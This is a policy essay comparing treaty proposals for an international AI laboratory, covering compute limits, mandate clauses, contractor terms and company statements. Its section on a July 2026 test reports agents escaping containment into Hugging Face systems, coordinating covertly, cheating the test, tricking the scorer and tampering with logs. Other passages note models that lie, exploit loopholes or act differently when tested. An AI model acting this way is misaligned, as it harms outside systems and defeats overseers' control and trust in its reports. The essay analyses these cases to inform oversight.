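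The argument begins with the claim that nobody knows how to give an advanced AI the goals its developers intend. Engineers cannot edit a model's weights by hand to install a goal. Scher and colleagues point out that models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. An international laboratory would recruit from the same pool of researchers as existing developers and start with the same methods.

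The staff of a joint laboratory also could not predict when a larger model would gain dangerous abilities. A higher limit for the laboratory would therefore be a guess, and the laboratory could train a dangerous model without noticing.

A superintelligence with the wrong goals could permanently disempower people everywhere, including those in countries that had voted against building it, whoever owned the laboratory that built it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, and Scher and colleagues expect that to require more invasive measures. Exempting a laboratory would therefore preserve the danger that the treaty was meant to remove.

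This is a good argument against a laboratory with an open-ended mandate to build, but it doesn't quite establish that such a laboratory would be as dangerous as any other developer. Scher and colleagues describe today's companies as facing a collective action problem, in which each keeps going because the others do. A laboratory with a legal monopoly could stop for five years without losing to anyone. That advantage helps little if the staff can't tell when to stop, so the argument depends mostly on the claim that abilities are unpredictable. Better forecasts of what a training run will produce would considerably strengthen the case for an exempt laboratory with a firm ceiling.

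The argument also has little force against a laboratory that trains nothing above the common limit and studies models that already exist.

### Whether a ban can last without one

Supporters of an exemption can reply that a complete ban may collapse before anyone has learned to control the technology. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) makes the closest published argument, though that argument is about the pace of AI development and doesn't mention a laboratory. Its author, Scott Alexander, contributed to Plan A, a proposal for slower development under joint American and Chinese supervision. He points out that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The New START limits on American and Russian warheads lasted longer, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026.

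Cheats also gain an advantage over time, because hidden chips keep working while algorithms improve. If the ban fails after twenty years of little progress on safety, governments would resume the race with much better hardware. Alexander concludes that governments should use the years of co-operation to make progress instead of waiting.

Scher and colleagues accept part of this. They admit that their agreement might fail, and that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. But their agreement leaves existing models in use, and safety researchers could keep studying them.

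The dispute is about whether that would be enough. Alexander wants AI systems as capable as the best human scientists to do most of the work on alignment, inside data centres they cannot escape. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems of this kind may be unable to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous. They also doubt that anyone could be confident that a system with the wrong goals was doing honest work.

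If Alexander is right, a treaty needs to allow some research on more powerful models. It doesn't follow that one joint laboratory should do that research, and Plan A leaves it to companies.

### MIRI's limits on training and research

Scher and colleagues include a full draft agreement in an appendix. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The two governments would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit others with significant power or influence over AI development.

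The upper limit is the same as the one Miotti proposed two years earlier. It would prohibit anyone from again training DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP), two models that Scher and colleagues use for comparison and whose weights anyone can download. They defend such a low limit by arguing that nobody knows how much compute makes training dangerous, and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

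Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. That would give inspectors a fair chance of finding an illegal run.

Better algorithms would shorten the time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After three years at that rate, the same 16 chips could reach in 27 days the capability that takes them two years today. Some advances bring larger drops, as when the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed to about a seventh.

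For this reason the agreement would also restrict research into more capable general AI, and research that could help people evade verification. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Inspectors would also confirm that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

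These restrictions would constrain a joint laboratory more than the FLOP limit would. A laboratory could do useful experiments with small models, but it could hardly invent a safer kind of general AI, as MAGIC was supposed to, if research on new training methods were illegal. Drafters would have to separate safety research from capability research, which is also the difficulty with the European blueprint's 25 per cent rule.

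### A laboratory by special permission

A related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, shows how a treaty might allow a laboratory as an exception. It is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The draft has the same two thresholds and adds a limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of an existing model. It corrects Miotti's counting problem by including operations in every number format.

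This version creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and a conference of all the treaty's members elects the other ten. Each seat has one vote. The council may, by a two-thirds majority, authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the agency's director-general considers safe. An exception can permit training above 10^24 FLOP under the agency's oversight.

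A joint laboratory could qualify. Ten votes would be enough and no member has a veto, so the ten elected members could approve it over the objections of all five permanent members, including the United States and China. Those two countries seem very unlikely to ratify a treaty with that rule. In the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would begin as the only members of the council.

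The exception would have limits, because Article I also forbids activities that materially advance towards superintelligence. The council could probably approve a laboratory that trained a few large models to test safety methods. A mandate like GUARD's, to keep building more capable systems, would probably require an amendment.

The council could change the general limit more easily than it could grant an exception. It can change the thresholds by a majority of the members present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes might be enough to raise the limit for every developer. Drafters who wanted a joint laboratory to be the only exception would need to require at least a two-thirds majority for any increase.

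### Plan A: companies under foreign inspection

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit organisation, presents its main proposal, Plan A, as a scenario in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July that the plan's six authors, who include Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, believe that people can slow the development of superintelligence but cannot prevent it.

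The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Chip designers and factories could sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would check the deliveries. The governments would then trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that they could find 98.5 per cent of these chips. They would move those chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors could inspect the other's machines and the equipment that monitors their activity.

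According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that let either government halt their work at any time. China and the United States could therefore each stop the other's training runs without a vote. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, write that the monitoring hardware would initially cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

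The verification technology is not ready. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (Friedman) points out that the project's own assessment lists core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or behind schedule. It also disputes that the system would work without trust, because each government would have to trust the initial declarations of computing power, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a pause today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

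Plan A would not require a shared training facility. Supervision would be shared, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies would train models below a common capability ceiling, which both governments would raise at the same rate. Each country would regulate its own companies, with no single global regulator. AI research would be public so that dozens of companies could catch up with the leaders.

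The plan does require joint decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a LessWrong critique, predicts that the plan will fall short of its goals. One commenter on the critique doubts that democracies other than the United States would have any real say in the plan's consortium of governments, because China would not accept being outvoted. The founders of a joint laboratory would face the same dispute when they wrote its voting rules.

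In a debate under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader wanted to confine advanced research to people with security clearances, with Chinese officials and researchers constantly present in American laboratories and their American counterparts in Chinese ones. Another replied that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could secretly use it. A joint laboratory would create the same problem by design, because every founder with full access would learn how to build what the treaty forbids. Inspecting large data centres would offer little protection if the method needed few chips.

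Public research has a comparable weakness, since a dangerous discovery would reach everyone. Plan A would try to slow progress in algorithms but would not ban researchers from sharing ideas. It also discusses a much longer halt, "Plan S", and one of its authors wrote in the same debate that Plan S might be even better.

Friedman also objects that verification cannot give either state a reason to keep accepting the agreement as technology, leadership and relative power change. Governments have barely started on anything comparable. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. When the article was published the next day, Beijing had not said whether it would accept. The proposal left out chip export controls. Even if China agrees, the system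 would be closer to the emergency hotline in Miotti's treaty than to mutual inspection of data centres.

### Who may build once the limits are lifted

Most of these agreements are meant to end, or at least loosen. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none with a test for when the whole treaty has achieved its purpose and can end. Their exit clauses mainly cover a state that wants to leave early. An AI treaty would need its own rule for ending, and the choice of rule could reintroduce a joint laboratory.

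One option is to relax the limits once a global AI project exists. Finke assumes everyone outside the project would remain under the original restrictions, so the project would hold a monopoly much like MAGIC's. Members could easily verify that the project had been founded, but its existence would not show that advanced AI was safe. The project would also still need rules for when to stop and resume. Finke also warns against requiring a particular state to take part, because that state could keep the limits in force for everyone by refusing to join.

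Finke describes a global project as one of MIRI's necessary conditions for ending its agreement. Scher and colleagues write only that the conditions "may include" a globally monitored project that proceeds with due caution, along with controls on misuse and a strong record of solving alignment problems. A globally monitored project would not have to be jointly owned. An American company with foreign inspectors in its data centres might qualify.

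Finke's final recommendation does not include a global project. Under it, a new organisation would propose the conditions within five years, and these would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest-built large AI data centre so far took to build.

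If the members accepted the conditions and developers later met them, the compute limit would rise in stages for everyone. If the members could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end. A government that wanted its companies to resume could therefore end the agreement by refusing both the conditions and the extension, unless the treaty let a smaller group of members decide. Companies everywhere could then train models of any size without passing a safety test, and no joint laboratory would have a right to go first.

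## Safety research or capability development: what the mandate clause decides

A treaty founding a joint laboratory must specify whether the laboratory may build stronger AI, and on what conditions. A safety-only clause would confine it to research on understanding and controlling AI. A safety-first clause would let it build stronger models once it had shown it could make models at today's level safe. Other clauses would let it build stronger models from the start, subject to conditions such as a compute ceiling or a vote of the members.

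None of the laboratories described in detail so far has a clause limiting it to safety research. The closest is the agency that states would negotiate later under Andrea Miotti's 2023 treaty, but its main job would be inspection.

| Proposal | Purpose | Type of clause | Condition for building a stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency in Miotti's treaty, 2023 | Check compliance and learn to control powerful AI | Safety only | "Compelling evidence" of safety, which could end the ban |
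| MAGIC, 2023 | Build advanced AI "as safely as possible" | Safety first | Proof that its current model is safe |
| TAISC laboratory, 2023 | Research alignment and develop advanced models | Capability with conditions | Stay below 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| CIGI laboratory, 2024 | Provide AI for safety research and other global benefits | Capability with conditions | Agency recommendation and council approval |
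| GUARD, 2024 | Do AI development too risky for companies and share the results | Capability with conditions | Stay below an upper limit that scientists have yet to find |
| European blueprint, 2025 | Pioneer trustworthy general-purpose AI | Capability with conditions | Board decision after expert advice |
| Allied partnership, 2025 | Train frontier models on the path to AGI | Capability with conditions | US decision; an international agency could inspect |
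| Intelsat for AGI, 2026 | Build "safe, secure and beneficial AGI" | Capability with conditions | Follow an agreed scaling policy |
| IOCCR, 2026 | Concentrate compute and coordinate safe AI development | Capability with conditions | No stated test; members could vote to pause |

Most of these clauses include some commitment to safety, but only MAGIC's sets the order of the work according to safety. Forethought's treaty text for Intelsat requires a "responsible scaling policy", a written commitment to add safeguards or stop as models gain specified abilities. The policy would need two-thirds of the votes to pass, but the text sets no minimum content, so a weak policy would meet the requirement.

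Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe the CIGI laboratory's purpose in two ways. In their list of institutions, it provides AI systems for "AI safety research and other global benefits", but in their diagram of the protocol, it develops and uses advanced AI "for global benefit". Under the diagram's wording, a laboratory that did no safety research would still be within its mandate.

### The case for a safety mandate

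Safety research can produce results that rival governments all want. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that both sides gained from preventing an accidental war, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets.

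A safety laboratory would also be a less attractive target for spies. If it published its methods and built no leading model, spies could steal little that wasn't already public.

Scientists from rival countries already work together. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, and that in 2017 China overtook the United Kingdom as the main foreign partner of American AI safety researchers. But most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-author, and the two governments have co-operated far less than their scientists have.

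The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) is a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (September 2024) asks governments to treat safety as a separate field and co-operate on it, "distinct from broader geostrategic competition" over AI capabilities. It proposes international funds for safety and verification research that would grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research. These funds would pay independent researchers in many countries, so governments could set them up without a joint laboratory.

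The 2026 Singapore Consensus is the most recent evidence of what rivals think they could share. Bengio and colleagues published it in July after a May meeting in Singapore. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. They took part as individuals, so the document doesn't commit their employers or governments to sharing anything.

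The contributors use the term "areas of mutual interest" for research and information that developers can share at little risk to themselves. Their examples are certain verification methods, risk management standards, some tests of how dangerous a model is, and the thresholds at which a risk requires action. They compare this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but collaborate on aviation safety. They make an exception for sensitive intellectual property.

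The Singapore Consensus bases this list partly on work by Bucknall and colleagues, who are more cautious about testing. They consider four dangers of working with a rival: the research might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. Verification is fairly safe on these counts because it often only confirms an existing claim, such as how much compute a training run used, and written standards mostly codify what everyone already knows.

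Bucknall and colleagues conclude that states will find it harder to cooperate on shared infrastructure and testing, though not that they should avoid such work. A computer that runs safety experiments can also train a dangerous model. The partners may also need detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure to estimate what AI hackers could do to it, and few governments would reveal that to a rival.

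Rivals can most easily share work on verification and standards, but that work needs little frontier compute, and existing national institutes could do much of it. This somewhat weakens the case for a safety laboratory, because a laboratory with its own large machines is useful mainly for experiments on powerful models, where rivals have more reason to hold back.

### What a safety laboratory would lack

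The laboratory would need access to frontier models to study them. It could download open-weight models, which Bengio and colleagues estimate are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability. That is close enough for much useful research, but some problems may appear first in the strongest models. For example, some models can now recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Without access to the latest models, the laboratory could not be sure that its methods still worked on them.

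The founding clause would therefore need to give the laboratory a right to access companies' models or allow it to train its own. Even training models that match the frontier would take nearly the resources of a frontier developer.

Another difficulty is that safety methods can make models more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answer they prefer. Developers use this to discourage harmful answers, but it also makes models better at following instructions and therefore easier to sell. Similarly, a reliable way to catch a model's mistakes would let a company trust the model with longer and more valuable tasks.

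Members would disagree about sharing such results. A government that leads in AI might withhold a method that could help a rival catch up, and every member might worry about a method that made dangerous models cheaper to build. If a safety laboratory vetted its findings, as MAGIC would, and kept its best methods secret, it would lose much of the advantage of having little to steal.

A safety-only laboratory could also struggle to recruit, because it could not offer the exclusive resources that Hausenloy and colleagues hope will draw scientists to MAGIC. Some researchers would still prefer a public institution with no product to sell, but weaker models would slow their work. The Singapore Consensus reports that leading developers now use AI to automate major parts of safety and oversight, so the laboratory could fall behind the companies whose models it was trying to make safe.

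### The case for a capability mandate

A laboratory that did only safety research would leave its members dependent on AI developed by others. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) warns that mid-sized economies that adopt foreign frontier systems may have to accept the values built into them and poor terms of trade, while those that limit their use to avoid dependence may fall behind economically and militarily. The blueprint recommends that these economies pool their computing power and develop competitive frontier models together.

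Cass-Beggs and colleagues point to global public goods, such as vaccines and green technologies, which companies and individual governments have too little incentive to provide. A laboratory with powerful models of its own could work on these directly.

There is also a safety argument for letting the laboratory build frontier systems. Brundage favours merging frontier AI efforts into a single secure, safe and transparent project. Its staff could act on their own warnings by stopping a training run, whereas a laboratory that only did safety research could only publish its warnings and hope that companies listened.

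The main objection is that the laboratory would create the danger it is meant to contain. Its founders would bring the best researchers, chips and models together to build the systems they fear, and the staff might not recognise when to stop.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers this risk for a project run by the US government, and warns that an incautious one could damage national security more than the status quo, in which companies develop AI with little oversight. Several of the safeguards it proposes would suit a treaty. At set checkpoints, development could continue only if the staff made a positive case that the next stage was safe. Engineers as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. A board of technical experts would have the legal power to refuse a new training run.

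Technical teams would also report on their models at regular intervals, whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities, and each time "effective compute" grew by a set factor. Effective compute takes account of better algorithms as well as extra chips. When she wrote, OpenAI's safety framework used a doubling and Google DeepMind's used a sixfold increase. If effective compute grew a hundredfold, OpenAI's rule would trigger six reports and Google DeepMind's would trigger two.

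Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the leaders to remain free to abandon the rush to AGI if they find they cannot build it safely. The purpose clause could make that harder. Intelsat for AGI would exist to build AGI, so a director who recommended stopping would be recommending that the organisation abandon its purpose. A better clause would have the laboratory find out whether anyone can build AGI safely, and let it proceed only if the answer is yes.

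The CIGI outline comes closer to this. In one of its scenarios, AI advances quickly without a reliable way to control it, and the laboratory itself refrains from training the most powerful models it could. The problem with *A Narrow Path*, by contrast, is that GUARD would start its risky work in Phase 1, before the "safe-by-design AI engineering" planned for Phase 2.

### Three projects under three drafts

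Three hypothetical projects make the gaps in these clauses easier to see. One team wants to look for patterns in a frontier model's internal calculations that appear when it lies. Another has invented a training method that needs only a quarter of the usual compute. A third wants to test how well an AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks with software tools, can break into computers.

| Project | MAGIC | CIGI laboratory | Intelsat for AGI |
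|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a model's internals | Allowed inside; unclear outside | Allowed, but only the laboratory may run a tier three model | Allowed, but not required |
| Training with less compute | Allowed inside; no standard for releasing the method | No rule for methods | Allowed inside; unrestricted outside below 10^27 FLOP |
| Testing an agent for hacking skill | No rule on how far testers may go | Allowed, but unclear who may run the first test | Necessary, but hard to square with the definition of "secure" |

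Research into a model's internals is the easiest case. MAGIC would work on making models more interpretable, so its own staff could do this research. In a footnote about the optional compute bank, Hausenloy and colleagues also assign this kind of research to people outside MAGIC. But their main text reserves advanced AI research "beyond a defined capability level" for MAGIC, and studying a frontier model might well count as such research. A university could not tell from these passages whether its project was legal.

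The training method is a harder case because the drafts mainly regulate AI systems and training runs. Under the CIGI outline, regulators would place each type of system in a risk tier, but they would have no tier for a method that made many dangerous systems cheaper to build. The phrase "other global benefits" is broad enough to permit the research, but it doesn't determine who may receive the result. MAGIC would vet the method before sharing it, but it would have no stated standard for deciding whether to share it.

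Intelsat's members need approval only for training runs above 10^27 FLOP. With the new method, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would produce a model that used to take 2 × 10^27 FLOP. A member could train it without approval, even if the model could automate AI research, because oversight of that ability also starts at the threshold. Intelsat could lower the threshold, but it would first have to learn that the method existed.

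Drafters can write a clearer rule. *Article VIII* of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft restricts improvements to the methods for creating frontier models if they would increase capability or efficiency, which clearly covers the new method. But it also restricts much else, including research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, some of which might be safer. And if the team studying a model's internals discovered a cheaper way to train it, the article could restrict their project halfway through.

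Testing an agent for hacking skill is safety research by most definitions, and the Singapore Consensus lists harder tests of this kind among its priorities. None of the three drafts specifies how far testers may go. To find out what an attacker could do with a model, they may have to remove its safeguards or train it to hack better. Under Intelsat's text, a model is secure only if nobody can realistically modify it to make it unsafe. Testers who managed to do so would show that the model failed this definition, but they would also have created an unsafe copy.

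Under the CIGI outline, only the laboratory may run agents that belong in tier three, but evaluators can hardly estimate an agent's risk without running it. They could therefore break the rule before they knew it applied. Drafters could avoid this by allowing accredited evaluators to run unclassified systems in approved facilities.

### When a test causes harm

According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, during an internal test of their hacking abilities in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

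Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that the agents had co-ordinated the break-in over several days on an unauthorised message board.

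Greenblatt's summary (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board, although each was supposed to work in its own isolated environment. Within four hours, the agents developed a general way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

OpenAI was measuring a dangerous ability, which a safety-only laboratory would also do. A ban on building stronger models would not have prevented the break-in, because the agents already had the skills they needed. At a joint laboratory, a similar escape could also cause a diplomatic crisis. If agents running in one member's territory broke into a company in a rival country, the rival might think the host government had ordered the attack.

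Whatever its mandate, a laboratory that runs such tests therefore needs a containment standard, and outside inspectors should check the facility before a dangerous agent runs there. The treaty should also require the laboratory to report any containment failure promptly to all its members and compensate outsiders for the damage. OpenAI reported the July incident to the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Host states usually grant international organisations immunity from their courts, so a company harmed by a joint laboratory might be unable to sue.

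## What private companies would do under each draft

Under some drafts, employees of private companies would build what the joint laboratory's mandate clause allows. Under others, companies would be kept out of frontier work, buy shares in the laboratory, sell it chips and computing, or remain free to compete with it.

| Role of companies | Where it appears | What the clause has to settle |
|---|---|---|
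| Excluded from frontier work | MAGIC, TAISC, GUARD, CIGI outline | Where the exclusion starts and ends; what happens to existing models |
| Hired developer | Intelsat for AGI, allied partnership | Choice, pay, instructions, ownership and dismissal |
| Non-voting shareholder | Intelsat for AGI | Who may buy, what they may learn, how they sell |
| Supplier | Allied partnership, European blueprint | Price, security and service during a dispute |
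| Competitor | European blueprint | Which safety information to share; conflicts of interest |

One company could have several roles. Google, for example, could build the laboratory's model, run its machines, own shares in the laboratory and sell a rival product. A treaty should make companies disclose all their roles and bar them from advising on decisions that affect their own products.

### Companies outside the laboratory

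A laboratory needs no contract with companies that are banned from frontier work. The compute threshold or risk tier determines which companies the ban affects, and inspectors direct companies' work only by stopping what is illegal. The clause must still specify whether a company may keep and sell its older models, whether it receives compensation, and when it may return to frontier work.

The allied partnership would exclude companies more gradually, through its first claim on new chips. A company that stayed outside could still train smaller models or build products on the partnership's models. Belfield would also let licensed companies adapt those models for particular uses, but inspectors would have to check that the companies did not pass on copies or retrain a model to give it dangerous abilities.

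Under the European blueprint, companies would compete with the laboratory and keep their own models and profits. They might still want to exchange safety research with it, but competition law can make that risky. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks American policymakers for legal certainty so that developers can share threat intelligence, testing methods and lessons from incidents. The treaty's members could exempt such exchanges from their competition laws without allowing agreements on prices or customers.

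### Suppliers and shareholders

Under Belfield's plan, cloud companies with experience of large clusters would help run the partnership's machines, and the US government would arrange land, permits and energy. Forethought adds that governments could commission power plants or redirect electricity to the project.

The laboratory could choose cloud suppliers by open bidding, but this would hardly work for the most advanced chips, which come from very few factories. It would need a price formula for those chips, because a sole supplier could overcharge and a sole customer could force prices too low to pay for new factories. The contract should also deny suppliers any right to the model weights and let the laboratory take over the data centre if it dismisses the operator. Without that power to take over, a cloud company in a dispute with the laboratory could stop the project by switching off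 the machines.

Under Forethought's proposal, the laboratory would sell shares to companies to raise capital and make the plan more acceptable to the private sector. Each stage of the share sale is meant to pay for a new training run, so large investors could delay a run by refusing to buy, even without votes. The treaty should restrict resale so that an excluded government could not acquire a stake through a company. It should also specify how much technical information shareholders receive.

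### The developer's contract

Intelsat for AGI and the allied partnership would both hire companies to develop frontier models, but neither plan contains a full set of contract terms.

| Term | Intelsat for AGI | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of company | Two-thirds of the votes | Governments agree on private partners before the pilot |
| Pay | No rule | Companies may profit; no formula |
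| Direction | Limits on the model spec, votes on deployment, a scaling policy | US government decides after consulting partners |
| Ownership | The organisation; two-thirds of the votes to pass rights to a company | Undefined; licensed companies may hold weights |
| Ending the contract | No rule | Companies may withdraw; no terms |

Forethought names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as possible contractors. Choosing one is a major decision, which needs a two-thirds majority, but dismissing one is not listed as a major decision and would presumably need only a simple majority. The United States, with 52 per cent of the votes, could then keep a failing contractor that every other member wanted to dismiss, or dismiss a good one without having enough votes to appoint a successor. The list does include enforcement of the organisation's "agreements". If that includes the developer's contract,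 even dismissal for a serious breach would need two-thirds. A treaty should set one majority for hiring and a lower one for suspending work on safety grounds.

The ownership clause gives the organisation the rights to "work done by Intelsat for AGI", but a contractor would do most of the work. The contractor could argue that it owns its engineers' discoveries. "Work done by or for" the organisation would be clearer.

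The terms of payment will affect how the company behaves. If a hypothetical contract covered its costs and added a 5 per cent fee, the company would earn $5 billion on a $100 billion training run, or $7.5 billion if it let costs rise by half. A fixed price would stop it from profiting by overspending, but would let it keep any money it saved by cutting safety tests. A better contract would cover approved costs, add a fixed fee, and withhold part of that fee until independent evaluators had accepted the safety evidence.

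### What a board could check

A board of government representatives would set the goals, but the company's staff would know more about how the model worked and where its weaknesses were. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. It arises in most contracts for expert work, but here a mistake could harm people far beyond the two parties.

The board could check physical facts fairly easily. A laboratory that owned the data centre could record how many chips a training run used and for how long, keep the weights on its own machines, and refuse to release the model. Belfield expects a joint project to tell its partners when a run will take place, how long it will last, and what compute and data it will use.

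Checking the model's goals is much harder. Forethought's outline would let members require, for example, that the AI not be loyal to any single country or person. The contractor's staff would have to turn that requirement into training examples and scoring rules. The board could approve the wording and question the finished model. But nobody can reliably find a hidden loyalty by inspecting the weights, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

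A scaling policy also depends on tests, and a contractor that runs them has many ways to get a convenient result. Suppose development must pause if a model can complete half of a set of hacking tasks. The model has a 40 per cent chance of completing each task on any attempt, and its attempts are independent. With one attempt per task, it completes about 40 per cent of them and development continues. With three attempts, it completes about 78 per cent at least once (the chance of failing all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent), and development must pause. The treaty should therefore let the board's evaluators decide how many attempts, which tools and how much time the model gets.

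*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a form of inspection that would suit a contractor. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents, and assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

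In a joint laboratory, the board should appoint and pay these evaluators, and the contract should bar the company from dismissing them or editing their reports to the board. METR's investigation at OpenAI shows that outsiders can learn a lot from a few days of access, but its investigators arrived after the break-in. Evaluators already inside might notice such behaviour in time to stop it.

Finding a breach would achieve little if replacing the company would be too disruptive. Only a few companies can train frontier models, and a successor would probably be a competitor that needed months to learn the existing system. To make dismissal a credible threat, the laboratory could employ a second technical team with full access to the code and records. The team would regularly try to reproduce a smaller version of the model. If it failed, the board would know that only the company had some of the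 essential knowledge, and could withhold payment until the company documented it.

In October 2026, CERN agreed to build AI models for physics with the French company Mistral, as reported in Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026) and Nikhef's *CERN en Mistral sluiten verbond in kunstmatige intelligentie*. CERN's physicists can compare a model's answers with their own measurements. A board overseeing AGI would have a harder task, because it would have no such independent measurements for most of what the model could do.

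The members would have to write the security vetting rules into their national laws as well as into contracts. Belfield explains that an American company generally cannot discriminate against non-citizens unless the government requires it to. A contractor told to exclude certain nationalities from sensitive work could therefore face lawsuits at home.

### What the companies have said

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the closest thing to a company promise to join a shared project. It says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would agree the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited this promise as a safeguard against racing, along with the cap the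 company then had on shareholders' returns.

OpenAI's promise to help a project that is close to AGI would be of limited use to a new treaty laboratory, which would need help long before then. A laboratory with a safety-only mandate would never meet that condition. OpenAI would also decide whether the project had suitable values.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) suggested that major governments could set up a project "that many current efforts become part of". Alternatively, developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grew each year. The post also proposed that an international authority inspect projects above a threshold of capability or compute, while companies below it would need no licence or audit. It contains no terms for the joint project.

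*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, omits the promise in OpenAI's charter to step aside for a safer competitor. Altman, the chief executive, expects only "periods" of collaboration with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before OpenAI goes further. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But a later copy of the charter still contains the promise, so it is unclear whether OpenAI considers itself bound by it.

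The company's June 2026 blueprint, which concerns American law, would leave decisions about the pace of AI to democratic governments and require a federal evaluation of the most capable models before release. The evaluators could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and if they missed their deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. A treaty contractor that took the same position would be asking for the final decision on release, which most of the drafts reserve for governments.

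Google DeepMind's leaders have supported co-ordination between companies. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Hassabis, proposes an American standards body, modelled on the organisation that regulates US stockbrokers and funded mostly by the AI industry. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body could also co-ordinate a slowdown. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, called Amodei's proposal to slow frontier releases "worth considering". Neither Hassabis's proposal nor Amodei's involves a shared laboratory.

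Under Amodei's September plan, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI, with government help where the law prevented this. The United States and other democracies would then try to co-ordinate with authoritarian governments. In November he called a pause infeasible and undesirable, and supported co-operation with China on safety while keeping export controls. In a paper on the US and China in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead AI development. Its stated views therefore seem more compatible with an allied laboratory than with one that gives China full technical access.

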